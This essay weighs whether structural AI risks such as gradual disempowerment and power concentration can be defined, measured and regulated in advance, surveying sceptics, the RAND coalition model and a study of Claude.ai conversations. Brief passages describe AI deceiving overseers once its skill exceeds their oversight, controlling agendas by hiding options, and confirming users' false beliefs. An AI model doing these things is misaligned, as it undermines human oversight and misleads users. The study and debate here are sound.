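# Whether structural AI risks are concrete enough to justify regulation in advance

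## What structural AI risk means and why sceptics oppose regulating it in advance

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from how the technology changes incentives, institutions or the distribution of power, rather than from one system's malfunction or one person's misuse. Two examples recur in policy debates. One is gradual disempowerment, the thesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. The other is power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain a growing share of economic, political or military power.

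Some people who worry about AI's effects on society want governments to act before harm occurs. In July 2026 hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures signed "We Must Act Now", a statement organised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The signatories want policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people (Fortune, 2026). John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied on X that this meant acting with no idea what one was doing (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). He objects to more than the timing, because a rule against a harm looks like guesswork if nobody can say what the harm is, how to measure it or what causes it.

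### Accidents, misuse and structure

The usual division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), two researchers at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, they criticised analysts for considering only the first two. An accident might be a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and hitting someone, while misuse might be a person making a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic video or recording, to disrupt an election. Their example of a structural harm is the role of railways in the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and so helped to turn a crisis of mostly defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue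 over how much the railways mattered, which suggests how hard it is to establish such a cause even a century later.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which works only while each state trusts that its weapons would survive a first strike. Better data collection and processing could let one state track another's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its own would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. They also suggest that AI may favour big companies through increasing returns to scale and make it more attractive to replace labour with capital.

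They test whether a risk is structural by asking whether the danger would fall if one person, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, behaved differently. If the danger would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare such a risk to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Structural risks are not cleanly separate from other kinds, though. After Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. These pressures were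 a structural cause of what looked like a technical accident. "Structural" is therefore a way of explaining harms as much as a separate class of them, so the definition does not give regulators a list of structural harms.

### Regulating before harm and after it

Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, through licences, caps and required tests, while ex post regulation responds afterwards, through liability and penalties. In *Resilience* (2017), Marchant and Stevens, two legal scholars at Arizona State University, also distinguish approaches that let a technology go ahead from those that hold it back. The two distinctions together produce four types of approach, and the paper gives an example of where each should dominate.

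| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of flu viruses) |
| **Ex post** | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (accidents with autonomous cars) |

Risk analysis means estimating a risk from scientific data and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits new chemicals because laboratories can test them on cells and animals. Precaution means restricting an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Marchant and Stevens would reserve it for work such as making the H5N1 flu virus more contagious, where an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. They think both approaches work poorly for new technologies, whose risks are hard to predict, and that precaution usually ignores what people lose by going without the technology.

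Liability doesn't require anyone to forecast harm, because injured people can sue afterwards and the prospect of damages makes firms careful. But the plaintiff has to prove who caused the injury. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone with lung damage from carbon nanotubes who may not know which company's product caused it, will find no studies of exposed humans to cite, and may fall ill decades after exposure, when the manufacturer has closed. Resilience is the capacity to recover, using monitoring that catches harm early, back-up systems and "kill switches". People plan these measures in advance and use them only once something has gone wrong.

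Liability is even weaker for structural risks. If AI displaces workers across a whole economy while every system functions properly and every firm obeys the law, there is no obvious defendant. A sceptic who opposes regulating in advance therefore cannot just leave the problem to the courts and has to rely mostly on resilience.

Marchant and Stevens thought AI risks should be handled through resilience. They called the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "diffuse and distant", and thought these risks did not justify giving up AI's benefits. They wrote in 2017, before ChatGPT existed, so "distant" reflects the AI of that time. They also conceded that the case for regulating in advance is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. For structural risks, that case therefore depends heavily on whether people could win back influence or break up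 concentrated power afterwards.

### Structural rules and model testing

Advance regulation of AI takes two forms, which people often confuse in public debate. Structural rules govern who may build or control AI, at what scale or on what terms, regardless of a given model's test results. Examples include licences for developers, limits on ownership, and caps on the computing power a developer may use for training. A compute cap applies even to a developer whose model is harmless. The second form is a legal duty to test each model, usually before release, by measuring what it can do or tends to do. A developer whose model fails can fix it and try again.

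Many proposals combine structural arguments with reviews of individual systems. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin want the law to govern AI as a technology as well as by application, and want officials to approve new systems before release. They argue that many harms, such as job loss and the erosion of privacy, are inherent in what AI does, so technical fixes will not remove them. But approval would depend on a review of each system, and it is far from obvious what a reviewer could learn from one model about unemployment across an economy.

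Rules aimed at structural risks also change the structure they are meant to protect. An expensive licence, for example, could leave the field to the few companies able to afford it. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer on designing AI rules, lists seven factors for lawmakers to weigh, including a measure's effect on the concentration of power. It also warns that decentralising the industry may make enforcement harder.

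### The sceptical argument in premises

The following argument is a reconstruction. No one of the sceptics discussed here states all of it, though Cochrane comes close.

1. A rule that restricts people before harm occurs needs a defined harm, an indicator (an observable quantity that shows how far the harm has progressed) and a causal model (an account of the steps from the restricted activity to the harm, specific enough to check).
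2. Structural risks from AI lack all three.
3. Officials who enforce a rule without them must fill the gaps by discretion.
4. Discretion of that kind invites arbitrariness, overbreadth and regulatory capture.
5. So governments should not regulate structural risks from AI in advance.

Cochrane holds a view close to the first premise. In *AI Must We Act Now*, a podcast conversation with Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute, he says that a would-be regulator must document a market failure, show how a rule could fix it and think about how the rule itself might fail. He finds no such failure in the case for steering AI, only the claim that "it could do something". *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock, argues that large-scale social disruption is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and that markets handle such costs poorly. This identifies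 a type of market failure, but Cochrane asks for a documented one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, sets a different standard. He defends "permissionless innovation". In a passage that Marchant and Stevens quote, he defines this as allowing new technologies by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will seriously harm society. That definition does not require an indicator or a causal model. In R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, a press commentary on his views, the standard becomes a "concrete, near-term threat". Gradual harms could hardly ever meet that standard, however good the evidence for them.

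The second premise comes mainly from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that such a large claim needed an actual model of the kind that economists and evolutionary biologists build. He said the model should include people's tendency to reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and their ability to offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff. A month later, in remarks transcribed in the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he said that anyone worried about COVID or climate change could point to models and check them against data, while two decades of serious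 talk about AI and existential risk had not produced "a single model".

Cowen was talking about catastrophe for humanity, so applying his demand to structural risk in general takes an extra step, though a short one here because Hendrycks's mechanism was competition and not a fault in one machine. The replies to the forum post show how unsettled the demand is. One commenter had built a rough model in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human aims, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds humans' ability to oversee them. The commenter said Cowen liked the model but did not count it as evidence. Another thought that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge". If so, the lack of a model reflects the state of the science and is little evidence of the size of the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* argues more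 sharply against Cowen that "it will be fine" does not follow from "we have no idea what will happen".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the most careful doubts about measurement. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They stress construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but they think this shows very little about its ability to practise law. Adoption figures can mislead in the same way. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. An official looking for an indicator of human displacement could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they chose.

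None of this proves that structural risks lack all three elements at once. Bourne mentions research that found an apparent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, but adds that it does not prove AI caused the fall. This harm has a definition and an indicator, and lacks only a causal account. The second premise is a factual claim that may be true of one risk and false of another.

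### From missing evidence to bad rules

Cochrane approaches the third premise by asking who decides what benefits society. If a statute tells an agency to prevent "disempowerment" but doesn't define the word, the agency's staff decide what it covers. Marchant and Stevens similarly complain that most supporters of the precautionary principle have resisted saying how much uncertainty triggers it or what a developer must show to satisfy it. A legislature can instead leave officials little to decide by writing a number into the law, such as a fixed amount of training compute. The number is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk, and the concern becomes whether it tracks the harm.

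The fourth premise bundles three failures, and vagueness leads to each by a different route.

A decision is arbitrary when no evidence would have led the official to decide otherwise. Without an indicator, two officials can reach opposite decisions about the same company, and the company has no finding to contest. Better science reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates of the risk from dioxins and furans that differed 1,600-fold depending on the analyst's assumptions, even though they were based on the same experimental evidence.

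A rule is overbroad when it covers conduct that does not contribute to the harm. An official with no causal model cannot tell which activities contribute to the harm, and has every reason to cover them all. Bourne fears that the wish to make AI "complement" people could lead to such rules. Much of the long-run gain in productivity comes from machines that replace labour, so a rule against displacement could restrict the machines that make people richer.

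Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms or other special interests. Where the law sets no standard, officials will rely on experts, who often work for the industry. Cochrane's example is banking, where bankers know the business best, ask for regulation and benefit from it. He suspects AI companies of similar motives, since a developer that has spent $100 billion on a model with a useful life of perhaps six months would like the law to keep newcomers out. If he is right, a rule meant to prevent concentration of power could increase it. But capture does not depend on the harm being vague. Few would call a bank failure an undefined harm, yet Cochrane finds capture in banking. His evidence counts against regulation generally and gives little reason to single out structural risks.

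Cochrane opposes not only structural rules but also official approval of models before release. He expects the regulator's first test to be a politically sensitive question, which would turn a safety check into censorship. However, waiting for harm can also lead to errors. Marchant and Stevens note that courts have wrongly held manufacturers liable for injuries their products did not cause, as with silicone breast implants.

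The sceptics disagree about what to do instead. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) urged a congressional working group to counter "premature" AI regulation with a moratorium. Cochrane would react to problems if they occur. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and they accept regulation where AI enters highly consequential uses. They warn against drastic intervention based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence, which they think would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They do not dismiss structural harm, and they expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, giving inequality as an example. Cowen signed the 2026 statement, according to Bourne, so demanding formal models evidently does not necessarily rule out supporting early institution-building.

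Zwetsloot and Dafoe anticipated much of the sceptics' list. Norms and institutions for AI, they wrote in 2019, would need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish violations. They took these difficulties as a reason to start early, while matters were calm, where Cochrane takes the same ignorance as a reason to wait. How much evidence a government should have before it acts is a dispute in its own right. Whether the evidence exists is something one can check case by case, with four questions:

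1. **Is the harm defined?** Two people who disagree about politics should be able to agree on whether it has happened.
2. **Can it be measured?** Some observable quantity should rise as the harm gets worse, and not merely as people use more AI.
3. **Is the causal path specified?** Someone should have set out the steps from the regulated activity to the harm in enough detail for a critic to find the weak one.
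4. **Does the rule fit it?** The rule should bind the conduct that drives the harm and leave most other conduct alone. An open-ended call to act cannot pass this test or fail it, which was roughly the objection of the economics writer Noah Smith: Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, wanted to know "exactly what the actions are".

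## Gradual disempowerment: attempts to define and measure it

The fullest statement of the gradual disempowerment thesis dates from January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control of their own civilisation even if no AI system set out to take it. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
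2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
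5. The systems affect one another. A company can use its wealth to influence policy, for example, and the policy can then make it wealthier.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case they might not manage to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate its people and avoid provoking them. Rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can act more independently of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes on AI profits. Oil states are only a partial precedent, since they still need human soldiers and officials. No society has yet run without human labour, so nobody can observe what happens when a government no longer needs it.

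### What would count as disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now produce more elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

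Absolute disempowerment would be fairly easy to recognise, because hunger and homelessness show up in ordinary statistics. Relative disempowerment is milder but harder to define, since growth and rising incomes could hide it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of catastrophic risks, defines permanent disempowerment more strictly, requiring both that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and that they permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. It places influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that scoring a society requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

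Political opponents would make those judgements differently. If a parliament passed nearly every bill its AI advisers drafted, and voters were happy with the results, one observer would see a well-served electorate and another would see a legislature that no longer did its job. Some researchers who take the danger seriously agree that the concept is unfinished. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for exploratory research towards a formal framework "that clearly defines it", and only for military systems. On the first of the four questions, then, the sceptics are right about relative disempowerment, at least for now.

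### Labour's share and consumers' share

A vague harm might still have good indicators. Kulveit and colleagues cite two figures to show how much of the modern economy consists of people producing things for other people. About 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) goes to labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. These shares overlap because the first divides GDP by who receives the income and the second by who buys the output.

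Suppose labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30% because AI did half the work. If pension funds owned the AI companies on behalf of most households, those households might receive the same total income as before, with dividends replacing the lost wages. If a few hundred families owned the companies, most people would lose income and bargaining power, but humans would still hold all the wealth. The labour share would be 30% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a change in the form of people's income from a concentration of ownership. Neither would transfer influence from humans to AI.

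The labour share provides some evidence about the second claim, because strikes lose their force when an employer can do without workers. It tracks only one step in the argument and does not establish whether the later steps follow.

Consumer spending as a share of GDP can mislead in both directions as a measure of people's influence. If companies invested heavily in data centres, the share would fall even if ordinary savers owned the data centres and planned to spend the returns later. The share could also stay at 70% while people's influence disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which labour's share tends towards zero but governments redistribute enough for people to live well. If AI systems also chose most of what those people bought, the spending figure would not show their loss of influence.

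The paper therefore proposes further indicators, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular content that AI produces, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether humans can understand it. Each has problems. National accounts credit income to owners, so an AI system's "earnings" appear as a company's profit, and tax codes became complicated long before AI. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects economic, cultural and social indicators of this kind. But a measure of AI's influence shows human disempowerment only if people lose influence as AI gains it, and Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

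### RAND's model of group decisions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have tried to measure influence more directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They begin by acknowledging that "no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking this erosion". Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision.

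The central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can get any outcome they all prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are human and how many are AI.

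A hypothetical committee of five people decides by majority. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three members from five. AI systems then replace the people one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
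| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three humans can still win a vote by themselves. With three AI members, the two remaining humans can't, and the AI members can outvote them. Neither the size of the minimal coalitions nor the number each seat belongs to can be used to detect this shift. The size stays at three and every seat still belongs to six of the ten coalitions, because only the mix of humans and AI members in them changes.

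A different change would reverse this result. If the committee dropped two human members and let software do their work, any two of the remaining three could win a vote. The minimal coalitions would shrink from three members to two but remain entirely human, so the size metric would change and the composition metric would not. Using both metrics can therefore detect changes that one alone would miss.

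These two changes correspond to two of the model's three pathways. Moon and Boudreaux call removing people from decisions human disenfranchisement, and adding AI systems to the deciding group AI enfranchisement. The third pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the subtlest pathway because people never learn about the options the AI left out. If software cuts twenty budget proposals to two before the committee meets, all ten coalitions may still be human. To capture the software's power, an analyst would have to count it as part of the deciding group, and the mathematics cannot determine whether it belongs there.

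The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux offer this as a reference point for tracking how close a society is to irreversible loss. But the description also fits a human dictatorship, and even a committee that requires unanimity, where the only decisive coalition is the whole committee. To tell whether the end state involves AI, one has to know who belongs to the coalition.

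### When people approve whatever the AI recommends

All three metrics miss the simpler problem of humans voting as an AI advises. Suppose that the five committee members are human, but three of them always follow an AI adviser's recommendation. The ten coalitions are all human, as they were before the committee had the adviser, yet the AI's recommendation wins every vote. The sociologist James Coleman recognised the general limitation in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), where he argued that an analysis of the power that rules confer helps to predict behaviour but is not enough to predict it alone.

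Boudreaux suggests in the RAND interview that people also track how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how broad the AI's authority is. These trends measure disempowerment more directly, but they're ambiguous. If officials used to reject 20% of an AI's recommendations and now reject 2%, they may have stopped scrutinizing them, or the AI may have improved.

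Adoption figures are also hard to interpret as measures of disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If every programmer uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of their work or be building things they could not have built before. Surveys and interviews could help interpret such figures, as could checking whether people can still predict what the system will do.

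The post also proposes testing human overseers by sending them cases they should flag. For example, if a benefits office has staff review an AI's decisions, an inspector could mix in fifty wrongly refused claims. If the reviewers catch forty-five, their approval is evidence that a decision is sound, and a low override rate probably reflects good recommendations. If they catch only five, their review provides little real oversight.

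A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* liked the idea but noted that it mostly detects failures that testers already expect. Staff may spot an error and say nothing because they fear liability, or report it to an institution that responds too slowly. Writing the test also requires knowing the right answers, which is easy for benefit claims and much harder for, say, long-term economic strategy. Still, overseer testing measures something that coalition counts and adoption figures cannot, and an agency could start doing it now.

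### Formal measures of one person's influence

Some researchers have tried to define an individual's influence mathematically, and their definitions can disagree about the same case. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) contrasts measures based on reachability with "empowerment". Reachability refers to which future situations remain accessible. Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and the situations that follow, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

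Suppose someone has two buttons, each of which opens a different door. If they are equally likely to press either, the mutual information between the button pressed and the door opened is one bit, because knowing the button tells you the door. Now suppose an assistant opens one of the doors at random, whatever the person presses. A reachability measure doesn't change, because either door may still open. But the mutual information falls to zero, because the person's choice of button no longer affects which door opens.

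Empowerment looks like the better measure here, though it can also fail. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a person holding a remote control for the universe would not have much power if they didn't know what the buttons did.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deals with a person who makes their own choices but relies on AI advice. It defines an index as the value the person could have reached alone minus the value they can expect to reach with the adviser. Both values are measured against the person's original goals. If someone could have reached 70 alone and can expect to reach 60 with the AI, the index is 10. If they can expect to reach 85, the index is −15, which means the advice helps them.

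This definition is exact, and it correctly treats good advice as a gain. But it depends on knowing how the person would have done alone, which nobody observes directly. It also leaves out advice that changes what the person wants. That omission matters because Kulveit and colleagues argue, in part, that AI could reshape culture, and with it people's preferences.

### Evidence from real conversations

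In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed the largest body of data on disempowerment so far, 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper lists its two lead authors under Anthropic, which makes Claude. Two other authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill alone does not count, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense.

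Because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, the researchers mainly measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe distortion of beliefs includes an AI confirming that a government plot against the user is real. Severe distortion of actions means that the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

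Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two each appeared at a severe level in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

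The ratings deserve some caution. The study reports that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale an error of one level could mean calling a moderate case severe. The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person who becomes dependent over months.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings. A regulator could not use this trend as an indicator until someone had worked out how much each of these contributed to it.

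Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average. This supports part of the disempowerment argument, because a company that trains its AI to please people may be rewarding it for taking over their judgement. However, in a further experiment, the researchers used a preference model, a system trained to predict which answers people prefer, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. This did not change the rate of such replies much.

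The biggest gap between the study and Kulveit and colleagues' concerns is that the study does not measure how much work people hand over to AI, the kind of displacement that matters most to the economic side of their thesis. A programming team that had handed over all its work would score zero if it had accurate information and no regrets. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and under 1% of those showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

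Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. Teams of humans and AI may outcompete humans working alone, and if the teams' work reflects human values less faithfully, such work will gradually fill the economy. The hypothesis is clear, but the conversation data don't test it.

### How specific is the causal model?

Economists have now built the kind of formal model that Tyler Cowen asked for in 2023, for one mechanism close to gradual disempowerment. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances to make good decisions. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, individual learning adds to the stock of shared knowledge, and AI advice makes individual learning less worthwhile. Each person gains from the advice while the stock shrinks.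 Modestly accurate AI can still bring a net benefit, but with very accurate AI the loss outweighs the benefit, and there is a critical threshold in the stock of shared knowledge.

Critics can dispute specific assumptions in this model. Its conclusion weakens if people who use AI study as much as before, or if AI adds to shared knowledge instead of only drawing on it. The model comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it concerns the loss of knowledge, which is at most one route to the loss of power. But it shows that at least parts of the thesis can be given the causal model that sceptics demand.

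*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates how many years institutions have before their decline becomes irreversible. It assumes that they lose 8% of their capacity a year and bases this rate on studies of other subjects. It reports that one of these studies found a 10–15% loss of skill per month among people relying on AI, which would compound to 72–86% over a year, about ten times the assumed rate. The simulation is also run with annual rates from 3% to 15%, but even the highest is far below 72%. Its dates for irreversibility follow from chosen inputs and are weak evidence about real institutions.

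### Would owners and voters let it happen?

The most detailed criticism of the mechanism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that its author describes as "very rough". Its main claim is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI (AI that does not pursue what people want from it) or leave some humans in charge. The author guesses that a scenario in which every human loses power even though AI is well aligned is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

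The economic objection is that if wages disappear, the income from AI will go to owners of capital, who are human. AI advisers could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AIs themselves earned. Kulveit replied in the thread that buying a share of the whole economy is hard during a radical technological transition, and that both property and taxes depend on the state. People living on dividends and transfers would depend heavily on the state continuing to serve them. The critic answered that property already depends completely on the state today. That is true, but today the state also depends on its citizens' work, and the thesis is that this dependence would end.

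Voters are in a weaker position than owners. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less, since politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, and AI-equipped security services could stop protests before they grew. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* largely accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence in this way, but doubts that the people at the top would. It argues that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control.

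Kulveit answered that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. An AI that works for an institution might likewise serve the institution's interests over those of the person nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought his parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. This history supports Kulveit's point, but it looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

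They also disagree about culture. The critic argued that people with money will decide what culture gets made, because they will pay for it. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what consumers want, and that people with very little money already influence very rich ones through social media. The critic countered that human owners would still control the AI systems producing the content. Neither side offers data on how strong these effects are. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reports that the opposing case proved more convincing than expected after an attempt to build the best version of it.

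### Why delegation might be a loss

Handing decisions to AI might also be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that some futures run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia. The organisation worries more about people handing over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse. It says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

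Kulveit replied in the thread by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If government AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that no human really made. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Alignment alone therefore doesn't settle who holds power. But the reply doesn't show that delegating decisions always means losing power. People delegate to doctors and lawyers without becoming powerless, partly because they can dismiss them. Whether people could take back control of a decision seems a better test of disempowerment than whether they currently make it themselves.

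### Could society respond as problems appear?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most of the work on this problem can wait, because it would develop slowly enough for people to react, and once it begins society will understand it much better and have powerful AI to help. It adds that if AI is aligned well enough to avoid a takeover, millions of AIs working as researchers could probably finish aligning it during the years that gradual disempowerment would take.

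Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. First, a company or country that keeps humans in charge may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Second, a remedy in one area can move the problem to another. For example, if AI destroys wages and the government replaces them with payments, people come to depend on a government that no longer relies on them. Boudreaux adds in the RAND interview that people may lose the skills they would need to take back control, and that removing AI from thousands of institutions would be costly and complicated.

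These reasons make a late response harder but not impossible. The case for waiting assumes that people will notice the problem in time, but the indicators examined so far would not reliably reveal it. That is a reason to build better indicators early, whether or not one supports restrictions.

### What a rule could require

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several rules, including human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI's ownership of assets and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. These proposals differ greatly in how well they target the harm. A tax on all AI revenue would apply to both a translation app for tourists and software that makes a ministry's decisions, and no existing model shows how much either contributes to the loss of human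 influence.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend a narrower option, a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. On the five-member committee, a limit of two AI members would guarantee that the humans could win any vote by voting together. Such a rule leaves officials little to interpret, and anyone could check compliance by counting the members. But a committee of five humans who approve everything would also comply, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will have strong incentives to delegate to AI regardless of the law's purpose.

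Adding overseer tests would close part of that gap. A law could require a benefits agency to show each year that its human reviewers still catch most of the wrong decisions planted among the real ones. People with opposing politics could agree on whether the agency had passed. Nobody has yet shown that passing such tests, agency by agency, would preserve human influence over the economy or the state as a whole.

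## Power concentration: what is being measured

Power concentration means most people losing influence to a few others, whereas gradual disempowerment means people losing influence to AI. Power concentration could happen even if humans kept full control of every AI system. The term covers at least three different things.

Market concentration means a few companies make most of the sales in a market. Control of compute and models means a few organisations own the chips, data centres and most capable AI systems, so they decide who else can use them and on what terms. Political concentration means a small group can seize or keep government power against everyone else's wishes.

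A society could have any one of these without the others. Suppose ten chatbot companies each have 10% of sales, but all of them rent computing power from the same cloud provider. The chatbot market looks competitive, but one company controls its computing power. Or suppose a president buys military drones from ten competing manufacturers, and only the president can command them. No manufacturer has much market power, but the president may be able to ignore the next election.

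| Sense | Possible indicator | Path to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Companies' shares of sales | Customers have fewer alternatives, so prices rise or quality falls |
| Control of compute and models | Shares of computing capacity, and who can refuse access | Others come to depend on suppliers who can cut them off |
| Political concentration | How many people must cooperate before someone can take or keep power | AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could have refused orders |

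### A proposed index of power

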